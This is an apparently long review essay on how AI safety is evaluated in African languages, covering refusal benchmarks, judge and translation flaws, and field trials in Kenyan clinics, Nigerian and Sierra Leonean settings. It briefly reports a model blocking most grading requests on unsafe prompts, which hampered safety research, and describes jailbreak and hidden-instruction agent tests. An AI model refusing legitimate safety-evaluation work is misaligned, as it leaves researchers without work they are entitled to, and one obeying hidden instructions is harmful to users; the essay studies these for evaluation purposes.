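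All six models are also at least a year old, and some are much older. The study is better evidence of how failing to understand requests distorts a model's safety scores than of how safe today's chatbots are in Yoruba.

### When a model learns the language

Comparing older and newer versions of the same models gives some idea of what happens as their language skills improve. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and several African languages. They sorted the answers into harmful ones, refusals and "deflections", which are neither and often come from a failure to understand the request.

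On average, models refused 78.1% of harmful requests in English but only 62.7% in six African languages. Confused deflections mostly replaced the lost refusals, rising from 6.1% to 20.1%. The share of harmful answers barely changed, from 15.8% to 17.2%, so measuring it alone would miss the models' reduced ability to refuse.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of *u* and *r* for successive model versions if every deflection counts as a failure to understand. The two Grok rows below use a set of 343 Amharic requests that excludes those easiest to refuse. The GPT rows use all the requests in six languages, so the Grok and GPT estimates are not comparable.

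| Model | Understood (*u*) | Refused, of those understood (*r*) | Harmful answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3, Amharic | 50% | 74% | 13% |
| Grok-4.3, Amharic | 73% | 75% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, six languages | 84% | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2, six languages | 92% | 90% | 9% |

Better language ability leads to more harmful answers only when safeguards don't keep up. Grok got much better at understanding Amharic but refused almost the same share of the requests it understood (*r*), so it gave more harmful answers, a result very close to what the formula predicts. OpenAI's models also understood more, but their *r* rose from 72% to 90%, and their harmful answers fell by more than half.

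The Grok result is an exception in the study, since newer model versions usually gave fewer harmful answers, and it depends on a judge that agreed with native speakers on only 57% of Amharic answers. The estimates of *u* are also rough, because some deflections (answers that are neither clear refusals nor real help) have nothing to do with language. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the requests in English, which it surely understood.

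*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar split among ten models in languages that included Igbo and Swahili. Harmful answers became less common where small models failed to understand a request, but more common in the more capable commercial models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), three models refused 88% of harmful requests in major languages but 44% in six others, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Their internal computations still largely distinguished harmful from harmless requests, so weak understanding is not the only cause of the lower refusal rate.

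A model's confusion also affects people who mean no harm. When Akinode and colleagues sent harmless requests to DeepSeek-3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, it gave off-target answers to 11% of those in English and 47% of those in Amharic. A developer who left a model's Amharic weak would avoid some harmful answers but fail nearly half of these ordinary requests. It makes more sense to improve the model's language ability and safeguards together.

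AfriGuard offers some evidence that this can work. The researchers trained four small models on about 46,000 pairs of requests and suitable answers, and published the judge's scores for two of them. In African languages, the safety score of AfriqueQwen3.5 4B rose from 50.5 to 73.9, and the score of Tiny Aya Earth, made by the Canadian company Cohere, rose from 50.3 to 68.7. Their language scores also rose, and proper refusals replaced many of the confused answers.

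The method was less reliable than those figures suggest. When the training answers also stated whether each request was safe and which category it belonged to, AfriqueQwen's safety score fell to 38.5. Its score for cultural understanding dropped under both kinds of training. Grok wrote the scenarios for both the training and test data, so the models may partly have learned to recognise its style.

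### How far to trust AfriGuard

Relying on Grok for the scenarios limits which harms the test can find. The researchers used it because other models had too little information about recent events in the countries or refused to write about sensitive subjects, and because they wanted to spare people from composing disturbing requests. But Grok's information about most African countries presumably comes from text in English and other major languages, so a fraud that people discuss only in Wolof voice messages is unlikely to be among its scenarios. The annotators could reject implausible scenarios, but their task did not include adding missing ones.

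The ten languages also probably represent only seven sets of local conditions. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba appear to share one set of scenarios about Nigeria and four neighbouring countries, and Amharic and Oromo appear to share another about Ethiopia. Sharing scenarios reduces variety but makes it easier to compare the languages within each group.

Translation has a similar effect. The requests were written in English, run through Google Translate and corrected by native speakers. A corrected translation still tends to follow the structure of the original, so it can read differently from what a person in Kano who wants help with a fraud would write. The annotators also assigned the safety labels and categories after reading the English version. They checked that the translation kept the same intent, but that doesn't show whether a Hausa speaker who saw only the Hausa request would consider it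 dangerous.

Another problem is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the same family as the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and LLM judges sometimes favour answers that resemble their own. The researchers had few alternatives, because other companies' safeguards made their models largely unusable for this kind of safety research. In a trial, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed 71% of the judgments on unsafe requests in African languages, compared with 36% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

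Favouritism probably does not explain the main result. The judge gave some of the lowest marks to GPT-OSS 20B, which is also from OpenAI. A bias toward Luna's style would also raise its scores in both English and the African languages, so the small gap between those scores is more trustworthy than Luna's lead over Gemini. Still, a second judge from another company would have been useful for the answers it did not refuse to grade.

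People checked AfriGuard's LLM judge only in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. They agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels, depending on the language and the type of label. They saw each label before deciding whether to accept it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had graded the answers first. In *TukaBench*, where native speakers labelled answers independently, three different judges matched them only 65% to 70% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks and judges differed, but the lower range is a better guide to what an LLM judge might achieve in Igbo or Chichewa. Nobody has checked AfriGuard's judge in Wolof, Twi or Oromo, the languages for which models have the least training text.

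The judge's rubric also contains leftover wording about Nigeria. The judge has to assess whether an answer suits "the Nigerian or other stated local context", and one suggested consideration is whether a Nigerian would respond that way. This should have little effect on the safety scores, but it makes the cultural scores for Zulu or Amharic harder to trust.

A more serious weakness is that AfriGuard's new refusal detector, a small model that labels answers as refusals or not, could have scored well by judging the request alone. The detector scored over 90% in African languages, compared with less than 70% for an existing one. But it read both the request and the answer, and in its training and test data, every unsafe request came with a refusal and every safe request with a helpful answer. A fairer test would include unsafe requests that received harmful answers and safe requests that a model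 wrongly refused.

### Models outside the tests

Azime and colleagues had many models label requests as safe or unsafe, but to limit costs they had only a selected group's answers graded. Claude Opus 5, for example, labelled requests but is not among the ten models with published scores for their answers. The researchers also used one wording of the instructions for paid models instead of five, and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the scores may be lower than people who use that feature would see.

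None of these studies reports how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 responds to harmful requests in African languages. Luna's results and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 make it likely that the best new models refuse well in languages such as Swahili and Hausa. This is less certain for Wolof and Oromo, and for the small open-weight models that African companies can afford to run. AfriGuard's requests already exist in all ten languages, so testing a new model would mainly require money for grading, including paying native speakers to read some of the answers.

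## Checks on the safety tests themselves

Many safety tests in African languages, including AfriGuard by Azime and colleagues, rely on an LLM judge and machine translation. If the judge misses harmful answers, or the translation softens harmful requests, a model will look safer than it is. The international network of safety institutes has examined both problems in Swahili.

### The network's multilingual test

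*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The work ran until February 2025. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, for instance to reveal a password), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Translation into the nine other languages produced over 6,000 new prompts.

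Singapore's institute ran the two models, and a third model judged the answers. People at the member institutes then graded them too, with a Kenyan team responsible for Kiswahili. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. The human grades averaged 85.1% across the languages for one model and 73.7% for the other. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score.

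No language fell more than about 10 to 15% below English. Results in Kiswahili were much worse on jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category of harm in Kiswahili, so a good result for one open-weight model is weak evidence of how another will perform.

The Kenyan team found responses that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. Some gave part of the harmful information before refusing. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word but included it in the refusal.

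Overall, the judge counted more refusals in Kiswahili than people did, but it also missed at least one, which began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Still, Kiswahili was not among the six languages in which the judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers. Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement, at 18.9%.

A judge can agree with human annotators on nearly all answers and still miss most of the unacceptable ones. The Japanese team published a breakdown for 400 answers from each model on one of the datasets. For one model, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability on 19 answers, or 5%. But the annotators had found only 30 unacceptable answers, and the judge accepted 19 of them, so it missed 63%. For the other model, it missed 40 of 81. The Kenyan chapter has no such breakdown, so even a low disagreement rate on Kiswahili answers wouldn't show that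 the judge caught most of the unacceptable ones.

The Japanese team pointed out that the annotators could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked. This probably made them agree with the judge more often.

### The test of AI agents

In its next exercise, the network kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models working as agents with simulated tools, such as a program for sending messages. In each of nine languages, each model had 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In Kiswahili, the stronger model handled 51% of the tasks safely and the weaker one 20%.

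That comes to 35% across both models, compared with about 40% in English. A gap of five points could easily be chance, but the results vary much more between types of task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that the two models passed, calculated from the national teams' figures.

| Type of task | Tasks per model | English | Japanese | Hindi | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | 41 | 36 | 36 | 23 |
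| A file or web page contains a hidden harmful instruction | 38 | 37 | 36 | 36 | 55 |
| A harmless request could lead to a careless leak | 25 | 48 | 54 | 44 | 50 |

When the user openly asked for something harmful, the models refused much less often in Kiswahili than in the other three languages. The 18-point gap from English is too large to be due to chance. Different teams graded different languages, and the English figures here come from the Japanese team, so stricter grading by the Kenyan team could explain part of the gap. But the Kenyan team also gave Kiswahili the highest marks for hidden instructions, so it probably wasn't strict about everything.

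The high score for hidden instructions may overstate safety. The weaker model passed 48% of the leak tasks with hidden instructions in Kiswahili and 4% in English. It may have ignored some of the Kiswahili instructions because it did not understand them, which would be a form of incidental non-assistance. If so, it could start obeying them once its Kiswahili improves.

The two LLM judges disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on 37.7% and 41.6% of the Kiswahili tasks, among the highest rates for any language. The annotators passed only about 35% of these tasks, so a program that marked every task as a failure would have disagreed with them less often than either judge did. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

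The rise in disagreement from at most 5% to around 40% has at least two possible causes. Judging an agent is harder because the judge has to follow a series of actions as well as read an answer. The annotators were also less exposed to the judges' opinions. Because the two exercises used different models and tasks, it is unclear how much each cause contributed. Regrading the original Kiswahili answers with the judge's verdicts hidden would be an easy way to find out.

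### What translation changes

Vij and colleagues give an example of a prompt that lost its harmful sense in Malay. The English version asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy", and the model responded differently to the milder word.

Errors like this can make a model look safer in languages with worse translations. Suppose a model helps with 30% of harmful requests in any language, and translation makes 20 out of 100 harmful requests harmless. The test will record 30 harmful answers in English but only 24 in the other language, although the safeguards are the same.

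Translation can also cause a refusal that has nothing to do with safety. Another prompt asked for the English word "Hello" in Spanish, but the translator had changed it to the Malay spelling "Helo". The model refused because "Helo" is not an English word.

Translators of tests for AI agents also have to handle computer code. If they translate a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the agent will fail for a technical reason. Seah and colleagues report that many Kiswahili tasks on sensitive information went wrong because of faults such as file paths that did not exist. The scores therefore reflect how the test was built as well as how the model behaved.

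Even a perfect translation keeps the concerns of the people who wrote the original. The network took 48 of its privacy prompts from a Japanese dataset, including one about testing the DNA in a lock of hair from a named man at a Japanese address. Canadian annotators found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything in Canada, where the poem has been out of copyright since 2016. Annotators can catch such mismatches fairly easily because they can see the prompt and object to it. But a prompt about a fraud that depends on Kenyan mobile money will be missing if nobody thought of it when writing the English or Japanese original.

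### Starting from African questions

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by starting with questions from 155 people in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. The contributors included health workers, teachers, religious leaders, bankers and lawyers. Their 8,091 questions, in seven languages, were collected in an earlier project led by Google. One Nigerian question, which a test writer in California would be unlikely to think of, concerned a belief among young smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

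Abdullahi and colleagues used a subset of the questions written in English. For each one, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote a pair of short conversations, one in which the chatbot follows all the rules and one in which it breaks at least one. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages. In the test, a model reads a conversation and decides whether the chatbot behaved acceptably.

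This design allows different rules for different countries, whereas most guardrail models have a fixed list of forbidden content. The researchers were affiliated with universities in the United States and Germany and with ML Collective, a research group, so a test can evidently include local knowledge even if no African institution runs it.

The table shows F1 scores for eight of the 15 models. The first four can apply rules supplied with the conversation. The last four are guardrail models with fixed categories.

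| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
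| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The scores in African languages are worse than they may appear. If half of the conversations break a rule, as the design implies, a filter that flags every conversation will catch all the violations and be right half the time. Its F1 score will be 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 67%. CultureGuard scored no better, at 67.0, although it may make a different mix of errors. NeMoGuard's score of 1.4 means it caught almost no violations.

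The fixed-category models had a further disadvantage, because a conversation can break a local rule without containing anything on their lists. Their low scores in English reflect this. Llama Guard is therefore unreliable for a company that needs its chatbot to follow Nigerian medical advice, but the scores don't show that it misses half of all harmful content in English.

For 11 of the 15 models, scores were higher when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. A company in Kampala checking conversations in Luganda would therefore probably catch more violations if it wrote its rules in English than if it translated them into Luganda.

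Machine translation is still the benchmark's main weakness. To remove bad translations, Abdullahi and colleagues had a GPT model score them, then discarded every pair of rules and conversation in which either part scored 70% or less. This cut the test from 3,572 pairs to 2,307. Igbo fell from 388 pairs to 98, and Nyanja, spoken in Malawi, from 144 to 39. They dropped Tumbuka, another Malawian language, because its average score was below 1%. The filter improves the quality of the remaining test, but it removes the most material from the languages that machines translate worst, whose speakers may well have the weakest safeguards.

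Four native speakers helped set the 70% threshold, each checking 20 pairs in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili or Yoruba. Nobody did this for the other languages, and the results for Ewe, spoken in Ghana, look odd. The GPT model rated the Ewe translations higher than the Yoruba ones, yet with English rules, models misclassified 41% of the Ewe conversations, more than in any other language. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability in Ewe. But the GPT model may be weak in Ewe too, in which case it could have passed poor translations. A native speaker could probably settle this in a day or two.

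### Does English safety training carry over?

Developers could reply that they don't need to train a model to refuse in every language, because it can learn from English examples what is harmful and apply this in other languages. They depend heavily on this being true. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a few with plenty of text. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it should know how developers train their models.

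Some of the training clearly carries over. Both models in the network's multilingual test gave acceptable answers more than 60% of the time in every language, though one officially supported only English. Abdullahi and colleagues state that no model in their test had trained on African-language rules and conversations of this kind, but several scored over 80 when the rules were in English. Aziz and colleagues found that models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally even when they fail to refuse, which also suggests that some training carries over.

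The transfer is far from complete. Every general-purpose model in UbuntuGuard lost between 11 and 29 points when the conversation changed from English to an African language. In AfriGuard, training on examples in African languages raised the safety scores of two small models by 18 and 23 points. There would have been much less to gain if English training had carried over fully. Some of the improvement came from better language skills, though, so not all of it reflects missing safety training.

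Abdullahi and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that larger models transfer more because they have seen more text in more languages. With English rules, Llama's score rose from 77.3 at 8 billion parameters to 87.6 at 70 billion, and Qwen also improved with size. But the larger gpt-oss-safeguard did slightly worse than the smaller one with English rules and much worse with translated ones, so a developer cannot assume that a bigger model will be safer in Zulu.

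A good result also doesn't prove that safety training in English carried over to other languages. GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in AfriGuard's African languages as in English, but OpenAI may have trained it on safety examples in some of them. Researchers could test this better by training copies of one model on the same number of safety examples, either all in English or partly in Swahili. They could then compare how often each copy refuses harmful requests it understands, both in Swahili and in a language absent from both training sets, such as Shona. If the copies did equally well, developers could reasonably concentrate on English. If the Swahili examples also improved safety in Shona, training in a few African languages might protect speakers of many others.

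### Which languages developers test

Even if training transfers well, someone has to check the result in each language. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing results by language instead of one overall score, and validating LLM judges separately for each language. It also recommends using tests that native speakers write from scratch rather than translated ones, where possible. The network's figures for Kiswahili support all three recommendations.

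The Forum accepts that nobody can test thousands of languages in depth. It proposes full tests for a few priority languages, simpler ones for others and a minimum standard for the rest. One criterion is the number of speakers, which should favour Swahili and Hausa, but the Forum does not say which languages belong in each group. AILuminate, the benchmark that supplied 400 of the network's prompts, covers English, French and Chinese, and its makers plan to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. None of these eight languages is native to Africa, although French is useful in Dakar or Abidjan.

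Developers describe their own tests in the documents they release with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 document for Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, shows how well the model answered school questions in Hausa and Yoruba, but not whether it would refuse to help with fraud in those languages.

This does not prove that Anthropic never ran such a test. A language may be absent from the document because nobody tested it, because the company kept the results to itself, or because the results are part of an average that does not name the languages. The effect on users is much the same in each case, since no outsider can check the safeguards from the document. To fix this, a company that has the results only needs to publish them, while one that has never tested the language needs translators and graders.

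Sonnet 4.6 is also no longer recent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November, and the company may have widened its safety tests since February. There seems to be no public list comparing the languages in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek test harmful requests before release. A useful list would need to distinguish between published results, tests with unpublished results, and cases where the developer has disclosed nothing. Without such a list, the evidence does not support a general claim that developers do not test safety in African languages.

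A developer that lists the languages it tested would also need to name the product it tested. Anthropic found in September 2026 that the safety instructions built into its chatbot improved a model's handling of harmful requests. A company in Lagos that builds an app on the same model has to write its own instructions, so results for Anthropic's chatbot may not apply to the app. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure in a language other than English could come from either the model or the filters around it.

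Developers can fill the gaps before they release their next model. OpenAI corrected and extended its safety document for GPT-6 Astra on two dates in September 2026, after publishing it. A basic test like the one in the earlier worked example would cost less than $3,000. Finding people who know both Hausa and biological weapons would be much harder, but a test of ordinary requests about fraud or violence doesn't need them.

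## Field trials of AI systems in African clinics, schools and businesses

Benchmarks test only a model's answers. In a clinic or school, what happens to the patient or student also depends on whether someone reads the answer, believes it and acts on it. Researchers have run a few trials that include these steps in Africa since 2023. The best evidence comes from one chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi.

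### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Patients at Penda Health's 16 clinics mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit, such as when the officer enters a diagnosis. The model returns a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, or, for a serious concern, a red pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge. The officer still makes every decision. Clinical notes in Kenya are normally in English, so if a patient describes her symptoms in Swahili, the model receives only the officer's English version.

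*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main seven weeks, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI ran the study. OpenAI also paid for it, chose the panel and took part in the analysis.

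Errors were still common with the tool. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, though the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. In calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

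A formal randomised trial of almost the same tool began days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Ambrose Agweyu, the lead author, works at a Kenyan research programme in Nairobi. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, an American health nonprofit, sponsored it. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or death. The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

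An NPR report, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), describes the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw count of failures was slightly higher among patients whose officers had the tool (102) than among the rest (94). The 23% is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers. The plausible range is from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial does not show whether patients benefited.

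Other results were clearly better. The panel was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

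### How rare a harm the clinic studies could detect

Neither Nairobi study found a serious harm that reviewers attributed to the tool's advice. This result is more reassuring the more patients a study included. If a harm occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A study that finds no cases among *n* patients therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of up to about 3/*n*.

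In the first study, officers with the tool handled 20,589 visits, so the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 6,900. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate up to 58 patients a year would be seriously harmed. The randomised trial had only 4,693 patients in the group with the tool, so the rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or up to 256 patients a year at Penda.

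These limits hold only if someone noticed every harm. The first study relied on Penda's ordinary safety reports, and staff filed only 12 for nearly 40,000 visits. Only 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. The trial was more thorough, with two follow-up calls to each patient, an independent safety board and a rule that researchers report every death within 48 hours. Formal trials usually have stricter safety rules than studies of a company's own rollout, so the trial's Kenyan leadership may not explain the difference.

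The rule also covers only harms that reviewers can trace to the AI. If a bad suggestion leads an officer to miss a case of pneumonia, the result may look like any other missed case. A trial can detect such harms only by comparing the two groups, which takes many more patients. In this trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Those numbers are compatible with the tool greatly reducing the odds of these outcomes or nearly doubling them. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

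Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance "safe" in their summary. That overstates the result because, as they warn in their discussion, the trial could not detect rare severe harms.

Whether an audit finds unsafe advice can also depend on who does the audit. Penda's own staff audited 100 cases from an early version of the tool in 2024 and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could have been up to 3%. An outside panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), also led by Agweyu. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. If that were the true rate in both samples, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The reviewers probably had different standards, or the tool changed between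 the two periods. Either way, the company's audit did not show how much harmful advice outside doctors would find.

### Second opinions for health workers in Nigeria

The Nairobi doctors judged the quality of care from written notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked whether doctors who had seen the patient would agree with such judgements. Community health extension workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic saw the same patient and assessed both versions without knowing which came first.

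The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and liked the advice. Academic doctors who later read some of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But Abaluck and colleagues report that the doctors on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. After receiving the advice, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections that did. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of these conditions.

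This raises some doubt about the fall in errors at Penda. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can look like better care. The Nigerian result does not settle the matter, because the tools were different. Penda had spent months fitting its instructions to Kenyan guidelines and to the medicines and tests its clinics had. In Nigeria, the researchers wanted to know whether a model would work "out of the box", according to a presentation by Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*

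Jason Abaluck, a Yale economist, led the study from the United States with Nirmal Ravi, a co-author at the clinics. The study could show that a revised plan was worse than the original, but was not designed to count patients harmed by revised plans. According to Abaluck's registration of the study, a fully trained medical officer was in charge of every patient. This was the right way to protect patients, but it means the results provide little evidence about clinics with no doctor, where such a tool would be most useful.

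### A mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone

The largest measured benefit is in education. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) randomly assigned 24 of 48 mathematics classrooms in 12 Port Loko District schools to use Gemini for half of their lessons, while the other classrooms had their usual lessons. The trial ran from October to December 2025 and included 1,763 students aged 13 or older. In the Gemini lessons, students shared a device in pairs and used a mode in which the model mostly asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer.

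Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside company wrote and marked, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.49. The researchers equate 0.26 with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries, which is a large gain from two lessons a week if it lasts.

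The students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Each additional standard deviation on the first test added about 0.2 to the benefit. If that pattern holds for the weakest students, the benefit would disappear at about 1.3 standard deviations below average, and students further behind would do worse with Gemini than without it. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35, while grade 7 students with Gemini scored 0.08 lower than those in ordinary classes. Only 16 grade 7 classrooms took part, so that small loss may not be real, but there is no sign that grade 7 students benefited.

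Secondary schools in Sierra Leone teach in English, although most people speak Krio or another language at home. The researchers tested the students' English reading beforehand and found no evidence that weaker readers gained less. The trial does not show how Gemini would teach in Krio.

Google DeepMind led the project, and Fab AI, an education organisation, led the evaluation. EducAid, a British charity that has run schools in Sierra Leone for over 30 years, carried out the trial locally, and an Africa-based company collected the data. The trial depended on people in Sierra Leone, but it was part of a series that Google is running in several countries.

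The main outcome was learning. The researchers also used another Gemini model to sort 113,344 messages by whether they were on topic, what the student wanted and how the tutor responded. These categories don't cover whether Gemini's mathematics was correct or whether a reply could have harmed a child, though someone could still check both in the existing transcripts.

### Business advice in Kenya

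In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a GPT-4-based assistant that answered business questions or a standard business guide. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average revenues and profits.

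The average combined gains for some businesses with losses for others. Businesses that were already doing well improved by just over 15% with the assistant, while weaker ones did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Their results differed because they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. For example, a shop owner with savings can try a discount and drop it if it fails, but an owner without savings could run out of cash.

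A benchmark would give the assistant the same score for the same answer, whoever received it, so it would miss this harm even if the questions were in Swahili and a Kenyan business expert marked the answers. Testers would have to track what happened to the users to find it. The trial's researchers were all at American universities, according to its online appendix, so a foreign team can discover a harm that depends on African conditions if it does the fieldwork.

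The loss was detectable because it was common enough to lower the average for weaker businesses. Comparing averages would not reveal one shop that closed after following one piece of terrible advice. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to each study. For the school and business trials, the last column shows what finding no serious individual harms would have meant if the researchers had looked for them.

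| Study | Led by | Exposed to the AI | How the study dealt with harm | Highest rate compatible with zero cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Penda and OpenAI | 20,589 visits | Staff safety reports | 1 in 6,900 |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Kenyan researchers, with British and American partners | 4,693 patients | Follow-up calls and independent review | 1 in 1,600 |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | American researchers, with a co-author at the clinics | Few directly, since a doctor treated everyone | Doctors compared care plans | Not applicable |
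| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Google and Fab AI | 871 students | Lower test scores only | 1 in 290 |
| Otis and colleagues, Kenya | American researchers | About 320 businesses, if the groups were equal | Lower revenues and profits only | 1 in 107 |

### African languages and South African voice systems

None of these trials tested how well an AI system works in an African language. There seems to be no published trial, from Rwanda, Nigeria or elsewhere, in which health workers consulted a model in an African language about real patients. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026) concerns similar workers, but it is a benchmark, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

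The closest evidence from everyday use is about telephone calls in South Africa, and it comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest. Lloyd Matthew, who runs Untapped AI, a maker of automated telephone agents with recorded South African voices, told the news site TechCentral that callers hang up significantly more often when they hear a robotic or foreign accent. He gave no figures, and his claim does not cover how often the machines misunderstand South African accents, which would be a more serious failure for someone reporting a stolen bank card.

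Untapped AI's own agents work only in English and Afrikaans so far. If a caller switches to another language, the agent asks them to switch back. Delay is also a problem because many calls travel through servers overseas. Bruce von Maltitz, who heads a call-centre company, puts the ideal response time at about 400 milliseconds and says callers notice a machine struggling after 700.

Companies may not know when these systems fail. Thapelo Nthite, whose company sells multilingual checking software, estimates in TechCabal's *Botlhale AI bets big on South Africa's multilingual call centres* (2025) that up to 70% of South African call-centre conversations are not in English. He says most automated quality checks can process only English, so people have to review the other conversations, which may otherwise go unchecked. Even if 70% is too high, a company that counts complaints only in English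 will underestimate the problems Zulu speakers have.

Jan Buys, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, told TechCentral that an AI voice with a convincing local accent could help fraudsters deceive elderly people who would be suspicious of a foreign one. Developers need to test for this misuse while they improve the accent for honest callers.

### The plan for 1,000 clinics

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The $50 million commitment, or $50,000 per clinic, includes technology and technical support as well as money. Adegoke notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (2026) that the announcement came about a year after the US government shut down USAID, its foreign aid agency, so some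 health systems may have few other offers.

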